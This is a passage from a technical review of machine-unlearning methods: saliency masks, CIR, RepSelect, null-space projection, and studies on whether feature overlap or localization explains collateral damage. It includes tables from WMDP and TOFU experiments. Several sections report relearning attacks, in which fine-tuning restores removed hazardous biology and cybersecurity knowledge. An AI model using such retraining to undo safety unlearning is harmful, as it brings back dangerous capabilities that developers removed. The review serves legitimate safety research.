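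1. Calculate the gradient of the model's ordinary loss on the forget set, once, before unlearning starts.
2. Give each weight a 1 if the absolute value of its gradient reaches a threshold, and otherwise a 0. The usual threshold is the median, which selects half the weights.
3. Run an existing unlearning method, but multiply every update by this mask.

If four weights have gradients of −0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.2, the median absolute value is 0.3. The first and third weights can change, and the other two keep their original values. Unlike SSD, the rule does not use the retain set. A weight that is important for all data will also have a large gradient on the forget set, so the mask will include it.

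Fan and colleagues combined the mask with random labelling, which trains a classifier to give wrong labels to the forget images. They judged the result by its average distance from a retrained network on four measures. When the forget images were a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the mask cut that distance from 7.15 points to 1.15. With gradient ascent, the mask cut it only from 4.12 to 4.06.

Nearly all of the large gain came from one measure, a privacy test of the share of forget images that an attacker classifies as never seen by the network. That share was 12.9% for retraining, 37.4% for random labelling, and 14.4% for random labelling with the mask. On the other three measures, the average distance from retraining only fell from 1.4 to 1.0. The mask also adds a setting to tune, the share of weights it selects. Freezing half the weights makes the whole update smaller, and that alone might prevent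 some over-forgetting, whichever half is frozen.

Comparing the saliency mask with a random one of the same size would separate these explanations. Fan and colleagues did this only for image generation; for image classification, they compared the saliency mask only with no mask. With the random mask, a model meant to forget aeroplanes sometimes produced noise, and it drew other objects less well than with the saliency mask. They show this with sample pictures rather than scores. In other tests on Stable Diffusion, SalUn removed object classes about as reliably as the best existing method (99.8% against 99.4%), with slightly better image quality on average.

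### Replacing the saliency mask with a random one

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues ran the missing control in July 2026, in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They made ResNet-18 networks forget one class at a time from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for ten classes per dataset and three random seeds each. Every condition began from the same trained network and used the same random-label loss, retain term, learning rate and number of training passes, so only the mask differed. They compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of equal size, no mask, and a mask based on the squared-gradient importance that SSD uses.

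All the networks stopped predicting the forgotten class. To test whether the class was still recognizable from their internal activations, Habbati and colleagues averaged the late-layer activations of five images from it, then counted how many other images of that class had activations closer to this average than to the average of any other class.

| Condition | Recovered, CIFAR-10 | Recovered, CIFAR-100 |
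|---|---|---|
| SalUn mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| No mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Squared-gradient mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask made no practical difference. Habbati and colleagues set a margin of five points in advance and showed that the conditions were equivalent within it. The CIFAR-100 results are less informative because even retraining scores about the same as the other conditions, but a linear classifier trained on the activations scored within 0.6 points across the SalUn, random and unmasked conditions.

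The masks were also not very specific to the class. Overlap here is the number of weights two masks share, divided by the number that either one selects. Two random masks that each select half the weights have an overlap of about 0.333. SalUn masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes had an overlap of 0.397, and a mask for a forgotten class had an overlap of 0.395 with one computed from retain images. SalUn mostly picks weights that it would pick for any class, which is expected because its rule ignores the retain set.

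Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to gradient concentration. Before they applied any mask, about 92% of the forget gradient's squared length on CIFAR-10 was in the last two of the network's four blocks and the final classifier. They argue that the update therefore acts on the same late part of the network whichever weights a mask selects.

An even spread over the weights would produce nearly the same figure, because a standard ResNet-18 has about 94% of its weights in those parts. The random-label loss that training actually follows is more concentrated there, at about 99%. Still, much of what the masks have in common may simply reflect where the weights are.

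Their follow-up experiment also counts against part of the explanation. They froze the last block and the classifier and trained only the earlier quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, so forgetting at the output doesn't depend on changing the late layers. On CIFAR-100, recovery from five images was much higher than with SalUn (59.0% against 25.5%), but the linear classifier recognized the class equally well. Updating the late layers rearranges the activations without making the class harder to separate. A simpler explanation is that the loss only rewards wrong labels, and training almost any set of weights can produce them while leaving the network's internal representation of the class intact.

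Fan and colleagues reported their largest gain on the privacy test when forgetting randomly chosen images, but the ablation by Habbati and colleagues covered only whole classes. Its equivalence tests measure how recoverable the class is, so they don't show whether a saliency mask protects accuracy on other data better than a random one. Habbati and colleagues also caution that gradients may be distributed differently in transformers.

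## CIR, RepSelect and null-space projection: weight updates filtered by activations

SalUn selects individual weights, and on images its selection worked no better than a random one. But the weights in a matrix don't change independently, because each update combines the activations entering the layer with an error signal from the loss. By filtering those activations before computing the update, a developer can select directions in activation space while still editing weights.

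### The two parts of a weight gradient

For one token with input activation a, a linear layer computes W·a. Training then works backwards from the loss to find the output gradient g, which lists how much the loss would change per unit change in each of the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is the product of the two:

weight gradient = g·aᵀ

The entry in row i and column j is gᵢ × aⱼ. If a = (1, 0.5) and g = (2, −1), the rows are (2, 1) and (−1, −0.5). For a whole text, the program computes one such matrix per token and adds them up.

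A training step of size η on this token changes the output for any other input b by −η·(a·b)·g. The spillover again depends on the inner product of the two inputs, and g determines how the output changes. If two facts produce similar activations and similar output gradients, unlearning one will probably damage the other.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap in a small Llama model. The gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the gradient for Madrid and Spain, but 0.54 with the gradient for the same fact in German and only 0.04 in Portuguese. The gradient seems to depend at least as much on the wording as on the fact. Sondej and Yang describe the 0.84 as how strongly unlearning one capital unlearns the other, but in this comparison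 they only compared gradients and did not train the model.

The product form also suggests why masks over single weights can miss damage. One large entry in a makes a whole column of the gradient large, and one large entry in g makes a whole row large. In one weight matrix, Sondej and Yang used the fact about Italy's capital to find harmful changes, then blocked them. The remaining effect on the fact about Madrid was 33% of the wanted effect on a paraphrase about Paris when they blocked individual weights, and 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns.

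### CIR: removing what the forget texts have in common

Blocking rows and columns is still crude, because a single feature dimension can contribute to several concepts. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) instead removes directions, as follows for each MLP matrix under training.

1. Run the forget text through the model and collect the input activations and output gradients.
2. Calculate the mean of each collection and its principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most around the mean.
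3. Subtract from every activation its part along the mean and then its parts along the leading components.
4. Do the same to every output gradient, using that collection's own mean and components.
5. Multiply the filtered vectors to form the weight update.

With m for the mean scaled to length 1 and pᵢ for the components, the filter for activations is:

a′ = a − (a·m)·m

filtered a = a′ − Σ (a′·pᵢ)·pᵢ

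If a = (5, 2, 1), m = (1, 0, 0) and the only component removed besides the one along m is (0, 1, 0), the filtered activation is (0, 0, 1). An update formed from it leaves the output unchanged for every input whose last entry is zero. Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and found that any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well.

CIR treats whatever is common across the forget texts as irrelevant to the facts being removed. This assumption is plausible for isolated facts, because the texts that state them share grammar and general biology with many other texts. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that it fits tendencies such as deceptiveness less well, since the harmful directions may themselves be common across the forget texts.

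They combined the filter with a new loss, MLP breaking, which lowers the dot product between an MLP block's new and original outputs until it reaches zero. They avoided cosine similarity because adding a large random vector also lowers it, and Arditi and Chughtai found that RMU works roughly by adding such a vector.

Sondej and Yang's main test used Llama-3.1-8B, with 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning with CIR once the model's loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for the two comparison methods, Circuit Breakers and Gradient Difference. An attacker then retrained each model on 80% of the facts, and they measured accuracy on the other 20%. After this attack, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the better comparison method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

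These ratios are less impressive than they sound because the competitors' reductions were close to zero. The final measurement also appears to cover only about 22 biology and 33 cybersecurity questions. The forget text was three short sentences per question that restated the answer, an easier starting point than the research papers used for RMU.

### CIR combined with RMU

Sondej and Yang did not test RMU, but Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran RMU's loss on Llama-3.1-8B with and without CIR's filter, then used a similar attack, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. Each cell gives two results, the first for unlearning biology and the second for unlearning cybersecurity.

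| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 / 65.1 | 64.0 / 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 45.5 / 52.8 | 26.7 / 28.7 | 49.8 / 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7 / 64.1 | 27.9 / 28.0 | 47.6 / 50.5 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 / 61.8 | 29.9 / 27.3 | 58.8 / 55.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 64.8 / 65.0 | 22.1 / 20.2 | 29.7 / 37.2 |

For RMU, the filter left forgetting almost unchanged but reduced the drop in MMLU score from 19.6 points to 1.4 in biology and from 12.3 to 1.0 in cybersecurity. Since the loss function stays the same, this is good evidence that filtering the update protects general ability. Without the filter, RMU's MMLU scores are much worse here than in the original work, perhaps because Xiao and colleagues used retain text from the same fields rather than WikiText.

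The filter made RMU's forgetting only slightly more durable. Retraining restored 23 points of biology accuracy without it and 20 with it. Ataee and Triantafillou found similar recoveries on the same model, 27 points for RMU and 30 for Adaptive RMU. The filter made forgetting much more durable only with the MLP breaking loss, so durability depends on the loss as well as the filter.

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for the recovery. Let σ² be the variance of the forget activations along some direction. In their simplified model, the fraction of a change along that direction that an attacker reverses in T training steps is:

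recovered fraction ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)

Here k is a positive constant. If k·T = 1, the attacker reverses 95% of a change along a direction with a variance of 3, but only 10% of a change along a direction with a variance of 0.1. The derivation treats the model as nearly linear in its weights, which is at best a rough approximation.

Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning, removes the mean and the leading components from the activations inside the loss. After retraining, cybersecurity accuracy was 37.2% for MLP breaking with CIR and 31.6% when this method was added. Removing the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6%, which suggests that the choice of directions matters here. The SRMU experiments lack this kind of control.

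### RepSelect: damping the largest parts of the gradient

Sondej and Yang developed CIR further with Adam Mahdi in *RepSelect* (June 2026). The new method filters the finished weight gradient instead of each token's activation. It adds up the gradient G over the whole forget set and splits it by singular value decomposition:

G = λ₁·u₁·v₁ᵀ + λ₂·u₂·v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction among the layer's inputs, each u is a direction among its outputs, and the singular value λ measures how much that pair contributes. RepSelect takes the 512 terms with the largest λ and multiplies the input side of each by λ_min/λᵢ, where λ_min is the smallest λ among the 512. It then does the same on the output side, so λᵢ becomes λ_min²/λᵢ after both steps.

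If the singular values were 8, 4 and 2, the filter would change them to 0.5, 1 and 2. This reverses their order, so the direction that dominated the gradient contributes least to the update. The filter leaves terms outside the top 512 unchanged.

Before calculating G, the developer trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set so that the model clearly shows the unwanted knowledge or behaviour. The developer then changes the weights in a single step and discards the adapter.

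The argument for avoiding the largest directions is that benign text activates them too. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading directions of the biology forget set account for 4.5% of the variance in retain activations, while the hundred directions from about 300 to 400 account for 3.6%. On average, each leading direction therefore accounts for about 13 times as much of the variance as each of the later ones. In a smaller Llama model, leading directions correspond to words such as "virus", "outbreaks" and "the".

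Measured by share of variance, the leading directions are more specific to hazardous text than the later hundred. They account for 19.3% of the variance in forget activations, 4.3 times their share on retain text, while the ratio for the later hundred is only 1.4. SRMU's ratio score, if applied to these directions, would rank highest the ones that RepSelect damps. The example sentences also don't divide neatly between the leading and low-variance directions. In a Qwen model, one of the sentences that most strongly activate a low-variance direction merely classifies the whooping cough pathogen as a bacterium.

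The paper's analysis of a later variant gives a better justification. To reduce performance on forget text as much as possible for a given disturbance of retain text, the step along each direction should be the forget gradient divided by the retain variance, with a matching correction on the output side. If one direction has four times the forget gradient of another but eight times the retain variance, it should get half the step, whereas an ordinary gradient step would move four times as far along it. On this view, the leading directions can need damping even if they are informative about the forget set.

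The researchers now recommend a variant that follows this rule more closely. It decomposes the retain set's gradient and divides by squared singular values. On facts about real people in Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of the forgotten answers after retraining was 23.8% with the retain set as the source and 37.5% with the forget set. Their main experiments still used the original version.

### What RepSelect removed, and what retraining restored

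The researchers compared RepSelect with RMU and four other methods on three models and five forget sets. They stopped each unlearning run once the model's predictions on WikiText had shifted by a KL divergence of 0.01. In all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability, measured after retraining, was 4 to 40 times that of the best competing method.

On biology questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the average per-token probability of the correct answer started at 16.0%. RepSelect lowered it to 2.0%, and retraining on related facts raised it only to 3.8%. With NPO, it was 13.7% before retraining and 14.8% after. RMU barely changed it, leaving it at 15.9% before retraining. When the retrained models wrote their own answers, word overlap with the correct answers was 28.3% without unlearning, 27.9% with RMU and 16.9% with RepSelect.

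The strict limit explains much of RMU's failure here. Li and colleagues accepted a loss of one or two points on MMLU, while under this budget RMU can hardly change the model. The researchers also tried limits up to 30 times looser on the same task. The other methods still ended above 11.0% after retraining, compared with 7.7% for RepSelect at the tightest limit and 0.5% at the loosest. At the loosest limit, though, RepSelect lowered the model's MMLU score from 71.3% to 49.4%.

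At the standard limit, it barely affected general ability. MMLU fell from 64.0% to 63.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and by at most 0.5 points in the other two models. The overlap between generated continuations of ordinary biology passages and the real text fell only from 31.3% to 30.8%, although this is a crude test of whether the model still knows the subject.

RepSelect's results are weaker for tendencies than for facts. In the animal-abuse test on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining raised the probability of harmful responses from 12.8% to 17.8%, only about 13% below the probability for a model without unlearning. The biology and cybersecurity forget sets again contained restatements of the tested answers, including those held out from the attacker. RepSelect therefore makes the forgetting of listed facts durable, but it is still unknown whether it would remove a whole field of knowledge.

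### Projecting an update away from retain inputs

Dividing by the retain variance makes an update small along directions that benign text uses. Null-space projection goes further and removes those directions altogether. The two-dimensional example from the first section, with forget input (1, 0.5) and retain input (0.2, 1), shows how. There, the smallest update also moved the retain output by 0.56 δ. To prevent this, the developer subtracts the part of the forget input that lies along the retain input:

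(1, 0.5) − (0.7 / 1.04) · (0.2, 1) = (0.865, −0.173)

Here 0.7 is again the inner product, and 1.04 is the squared length of the retain input. The result is at right angles to (0.2, 1), so an update built from it cannot move the retain output. Its inner product with the forget input is 0.779, and dividing by that number restores the full shift:

ΔW = δ · (0.865, −0.173) / 0.779 = δ · (1, −0.2) / 0.9

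ΔW · (1, 0.5) = δ

ΔW · (0.2, 1) = 0

This is the update mentioned in the first section, and it is 27% larger than the unprojected one. In general, the size grows by a factor of 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the inputs. Here θ is about 52 degrees. At 10 degrees, the update would have to be almost six times as large as the unprojected one.

With many retain inputs, the developer protects every direction they span. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) uses a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the retain inputs. The projector I − U·Uᵀ removes everything along those vectors, so the update uses only what remains.

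In two dimensions, a second retain input that is linearly independent of the first leaves no direction for the weight update. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 linearly independent retain activations have the same effect, and a few long Wikipedia articles contain more tokens than that. Practical methods therefore protect only the directions in which retain activations are strong.

### The null-space method of November 2026

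Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, set this limit with a threshold. Their method, UUE, collects the MLP outputs for all retain tokens as the columns of a matrix H_R and calculates H_R·H_Rᵀ. Each eigenvalue of this product measures how much the retain text uses one direction. The projector N keeps only directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ, which limits the total retain shift:

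‖ΔU·N·H_R‖ ≤ √γ · ‖ΔU·N‖

Adding (0.3, 1) to the example as a second retain input gives eigenvalues of about 2.13 and 0.005. Neither is zero, so every update direction changes at least one retain output, but a threshold of 0.01 still allows updates along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue. An update in that direction that moves the forget output by δ shifts each retain output by about 6% of δ. If the second retain input were (1, 0) instead, the smaller eigenvalue would be 0.82, and the same threshold would allow no updates.

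The projection restricts forgetting in the same way. The edit can act only on N·H_F, the component of the forget activations H_F that lies in the free directions. Wang and colleagues note that if N·H_F is zero, no permitted update can change the forget activations. A lower threshold protects retain text better but makes this problem worse.

Within the free directions, UUE pushes each forget activation towards the opposite of an activation that would make the original answer more likely. The new weights go into a separate adapter matrix after the MLP block, so anyone with the model files can remove it. In tests on fictional authors, scores on the knowledge the model was meant to keep were clearly lower without the projection.

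The comparison with RMU is much less convincing. On Zephyr-7B, Wang and colleagues report 37.0% in biology, 33.8% in cybersecurity and 48.7% on MMLU for UUE, against 40.9%, 30.4% and 42.4% for RMU. Li and colleagues' published RMU scores for this model are better than UUE's on all three tests. For Yi-34B, Wang and colleagues report the same RMU scores as Li and colleagues in cybersecurity and on MMLU, but 51.2% instead of 30.7% in biology. UUE's biology score of 45.2% is better than the first figure but worse than the second. Wang and colleagues did not test either method under further training.

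### Projecting the gradient in KUDA

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, project the weight gradient at each step, which changes the model's own weights. The loss turns activations on forget text away from their original direction. They found that a strict null space blocks forgetting when forget and retain text overlap. A developer therefore starts with strong forgetting, tightens the null-space threshold until forgetting begins to fail, and then chooses a slightly looser value.

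| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.8 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| | RMU | 29.2 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| | KUDA | 29.9 | 26.8 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 59.6 | 41.9 | 63.3 |
| | RMU | 30.0 | 26.3 | 58.3 |
| | KUDA | 29.2 | 25.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 74.2 | 45.1 | 73.0 |
| | RMU | 36.5 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| | KUDA | 28.4 | 26.2 | 68.9 |

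KUDA and RMU are practically tied on Zephyr-7B, where RMU's scores match those reported by other teams. KUDA has a small lead on Llama and a large one on Qwen, though RMU may have had poor settings there.

Fang and colleagues also replaced WikiText with harmless text close to the forget set. RMU then scored 33.2% in biology, 26.6% in cybersecurity and 51.9% on MMLU, while KUDA scored 32.0%, 26.5% and 54.5%. RMU forgot much more in this test than it did with same-subject retain text in the SRMU paper, and more than SRMU did in that paper. Fang and colleagues tuned RMU until it forgot as much as KUDA, and its MMLU score was about the same as in the SRMU paper. The two papers' retain texts may differ, but the result casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' claim that RMU's failure in this setting is structural.

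The projection alone doesn't explain KUDA's advantage. In the same setting, replacing a weighted retain loss with the projection raised MMLU from 52.5% to 55.5% with KUDA's loss, but lowered it from 51.9% to 51.2% with RMU's. CIR's filter helped RMU a great deal in the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, so the effect of a filter depends on how it chooses directions and on what it replaces. Fang and colleagues tested KUDA against adversarial prompts and low-precision rounding of the weights, but not against retraining.

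### Selectivity without leaving the weights

A weight update can have no effect on retain queries, as the two-dimensional example shows, because the retain activations have no component along the directions that the edit uses. *Nullify* (2026) nevertheless attributes the conflict between forgetting and utility to weight editing itself, calling it "an artifact of operating in parameter space". It instead steers activations at run time, with a correction that vanishes on retain queries for the same reason.

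UUE's adapter is an example of this equivalence. The last step of the MLP block multiplies by a matrix W, and the adapter then multiplies the result by U. A developer could store the product U·W as the block's new weights, multiply any bias by U, and get exactly the same outputs without an adapter. Storing the edit in the weights instead of an adapter affects how easily someone can remove it, but not how selective it is.

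Chen and colleagues' criticism of "indiscriminate" perturbation therefore applies to plain gradient ascent but not to weight edits in general. The most direct evidence comes from RMU with CIR, where filtering the weight update kept MMLU scores 11 to 18 points higher at nearly the same level of forgetting.

It is less clear how finely these methods can separate neighbouring subjects, because none of the experiments with CIR, RepSelect or KUDA gives separate scores for virology or computer security, the subjects that RMU damages most. A developer using null-space projection would have to include introductory virology in the retain text to preserve it, which could remove the directions needed to forget the hazardous part.

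## Experiments on whether shared features cause the damage

SRMU, CIR and null-space projection are based on two assumptions. The first is that unlearning harms benign abilities because forget text and retain text use the same internal features. The second is that developers can remove knowledge with less damage if they find where the model stores it. Either could be true without the other, and researchers have tested them separately.

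### Damage near the forget set

*TOFU* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of fictitious authors, reports an early sign of the first effect. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of these authors, its answers about the remaining ones deteriorated faster than its answers about real authors. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) later compared activations and found that retained facts are damaged more when their representations lie closer to those of the forget set.

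Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved a version of this for linear regression. They delete one example by gradient ascent and compare the result with retraining. If x_f is the deleted example and x_q a retained one, then with enough data:

extra squared error on x_q ≈ C · (x_q · x_f)²

Because C is the same for every retained example, one with half the inner product of another suffers a quarter of the damage. They also studied training on random labels for the forget examples while training on the true labels of all the retained data. In their simplified model, this restores the right predictions on the retained examples but not on new examples nearby, so a good score on the retain set doesn't show that the model is right on those too.

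In their explanation, overlap spreads an error to nearby examples, but the error itself comes from training the forget examples towards a target that a retrained model would not produce. In image experiments, they replaced random labels as the targets with predictions from a small network trained on nearby retained examples. The unlearned network then matched a retrained one much more closely, especially on examples near the forget set.

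The unlearning method also matters in language models. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly facts are connected to one another. Before unlearning, well-connected facts were easier to recall, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a form of gradient ascent, the correlations were −0.14 to −0.25, so well-connected facts tended to be harder to recall. After another method, the correlations stayed positive. These correlations are weak evidence of causation, since facts that are close together also tend to share a topic and style of wording.

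### Six models with different amounts of overlap

In September 2026, Wybitul and colleagues changed the feature overlap directly by training six models on the same text in different ways. The text was English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens, with 3.7% from biology articles. Biology was the subject to forget. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the adjacent subjects, and everything else was the retain set.

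To vary the overlap, they used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced SGTM to concentrate a subject in a few designated parameters, which a developer can then delete. In every layer, Wybitul and colleagues set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. An SGTM step treats articles in three ways:

- On a biology article, only the set-aside parameters change.
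- On a random 10% of other articles, the program switches the set-aside parameters off and trains the rest.
- On the remaining 90%, all parameters change as usual.

Wybitul and colleagues trained one model without SGTM and the others with it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps. They kept the set-aside parameters after training because they wanted SGTM only for its effect on overlap.

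Their main measure, the Variance Entanglement Score, has this form:

score = (S_forget + S_retain) / (½ · (d_forget² + d_retain²))

S is the average squared distance of a set's points from their own mean, and d is the distance from that mean to the mean of all points. Suppose the retain points lie at 0 and 2 on a line and the forget points at 4 and 6. For both sets, S is 1 and d is 2, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget points move to 1 and 3, d falls to 0.5 for both sets and the score rises to 8.

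This score and two other measures of distance between sets of points all showed less overlap in models with more SGTM, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the separation between retain text and adjacent text, which SGTM treats alike. That separation also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They then ran the same three unlearning algorithms on every model, with the same data and settings and no information about the set-aside parameters. The algorithms were RMU, Weight Divergence Regularization (WDR) and Weighted Gradient Ascent (WGA). WGA gives the most weight to tokens the model predicts confidently and also trains on retain text. They ran each algorithm with four to six settings and five random seeds. They compared results at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of a correct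 token had fallen by about a third.

| Algorithm | Retain damage in the most entangled model, relative to the least entangled ones | Same pattern on adjacent subjects? |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times | yes, also about 4 times |
| WDR | about 1.3 times | yes, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear order |

The WGA result is the most convincing. Its trade-offs fall into the same two groups as the overlap scores, with the models at 0–40% SGTM in one and those at 60–100% in the other. RMU fits this pattern less well, because the 20% model did about as well as the models with little overlap. RMU's damage to retain text was also about a hundredth of WDR's, so the fourfold ratio compares two very small numbers.

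Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change other properties along with overlap. One likely example is location, because SGTM gathers biology knowledge into a few parameters. The forget gradient may be concentrated there, which could spare other knowledge even if overlapping activations did no harm. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the two assumptions. It also used only one model for each level of SGTM, and the five seeds varied only the unlearning, so the results don't show how much the effect would differ between training runs.

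The direction of the effect probably carries over to large language models, but the size may not. The models in these experiments have less than 4% as many parameters as Zephyr-7B and were trained only on Wikipedia. The experiments also measured damage by next-token loss, which may not match drops in question-answering scores. Biology is also easier to separate from history and geography than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. RMU showed no clear benefit from lower overlap on the adjacent subjects, which come closest to that harder case.

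### Why varying the text shows less

Earlier experiments kept the model fixed and varied the forget set. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* sorted training images by their distance from the average activation and drew forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the average entanglement scores of these sets ranged from 310 to 1,612. Every method did worse when entanglement was high, especially those that assign wrong labels.

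But each level of entanglement involved different images, and some may be harder to forget for other reasons. The same researchers found that the difficulty also depends on how strongly a network has memorized the forget images. Changing the retain text, as in SRMU's same-subject test, has a similar problem, because it also changes which knowledge the retain loss protects. Wybitul and colleagues used the same texts for all six models in training, unlearning and testing, so differences in the data can't explain the differences in damage.

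### Overlap in words and overlap in representations

That design also separates two meanings of "entanglement": overlap in words and overlap in representations. Overlap in words was identical for all six models because it depends only on the texts, while overlap in representations also depends on the model and varied along with the damage. The shared-word percentages that Chen and colleagues cite for SRMU's test measure only overlap in words.

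Wording still has a strong influence on representations. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made models forget facts about particular people and tested three kinds of neighbouring question. If the forget set included a question about when J. K. Rowling was born, the first kind was about other writers and the second was about people connected with Rowling, such as Emma Watson. The third kind had the same sentence form but an unrelated subject, such as when Nelson Mandela was born. Accuracy fell most on the third kind.

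To find such questions, Chang and Lee replaced names and dates with placeholders and counted the edits needed to turn one question into another:

similarity = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer question

Changing "When was [PERSON] born?" to "Where was [PERSON] born?" takes two character edits. The longer question has 24 characters, so the similarity is 0.92 (1 − 2/24), although one question is about a date and the other about a place.

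*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that, after unlearning, activations and gradients for the forgotten material were more similar to those for text with the same syntax than to those for text on the same topic. In *RepSelect*, the gradient for a fact about a capital city overlapped by 84% with that for a fact about another capital, but by only 7–10% with those for facts of another type, such as water containing hydrogen.

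Counting shared words would miss much of this because it ignores how the words are arranged. But these experiments used short factual statements and questions, and sentence form may matter less in the research papers used to unlearn hazardous biology.

Overlap in representations is therefore a probable cause of collateral damage, though the target of the unlearning matters too. This supports SRMU's importance map only indirectly, because Wybitul and colleagues compared whole activations. Their results don't show that scores for single feature dimensions can identify the harmful overlap.

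### Planting facts in known parameters

Testing the second assumption requires knowing where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose the location before the model learned the facts. They worked with value vectors, the vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream.

1. They trained a model on the TOFU facts to keep, with all parameters free to change.
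2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the facts to forget by changing only those.
3. They unlearned these facts by changing either the same vectors or another random 10%.

They repeated this with four unlearning losses, two models and five seeds. The table shows the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, where higher is better.

| Loss | Llama-3.1-8B, right vectors | Llama-3.1-8B, other vectors | OLMo2-7B, right vectors | OLMo2-7B, other vectors |
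|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the right vectors made no measurable difference. A second measure, forgetting when the model still had 95% of its utility, gave the same result, and all 16 p-values were above 0.3. With only five seeds, a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the differences had no consistent direction.

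Lee and colleagues also tested whether the losses were too indirect to benefit from the right location. They trained the MLP outputs in each layer to match those of a model that had never learned the forget facts. Changing the other vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones. Published methods for finding the right vectors did no better, and with NPO, three of them gave worse trade-offs than a random choice in both models. On images, Habbati and colleagues found no benefit from SalUn's mask over a random one.

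One reason may be that the right vectors also held other knowledge, since the model had already used them in pre-training and in learning the facts to keep. An edit confined to those vectors could still damage that knowledge. Lee and colleagues caution that facts planted in 10% of the value vectors may behave differently from facts learned with every parameter. They also didn't test whether the forgotten facts came back after further training.

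### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) ran such a test. They planted invented personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the invented people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights. Training on a person's details changed only the weights of that person's group, while training on ordinary text changed all the weights. They chose three groups for the models to forget and three to keep. With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models didn't memorize the details well enough to be useful.

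Their precision score is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups shows more sign of editing than a random weight outside them, so chance is 0.5. They tested SimNPO and two methods that try to locate the right components before editing, AlphaEdit and MemFlex. For comparison, they included OracleGrad, which is given the correct weights and updates only those, with gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. Each cell gives the email results for the smaller and the larger model.

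| Method | Forget answers still correct (% of tokens) | Change in MMLU (points) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 37.1 | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 1.6 | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 9.8 | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6 / 1.6 | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

The existing methods don't find the planted weights. In the larger model, MemFlex still caused as much forgetting as OracleGrad for the same drop on MMLU, but the probability the model gave to the answers it should have kept fell almost to zero.

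Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant to leaking phone and licence numbers.

The LACUNA paper concludes that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. But OracleGrad uses a different loss from its competitors as well as changing different weights, and the paper reports no run with the same loss and a random mask of equal size. Lee and colleagues ran that control and found no benefit from targeting. LACUNA also favours OracleGrad by design, because the personal details to keep are in weights that OracleGrad never changes, a separation that isn't guaranteed in real models.

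### Choosing weights by what they do

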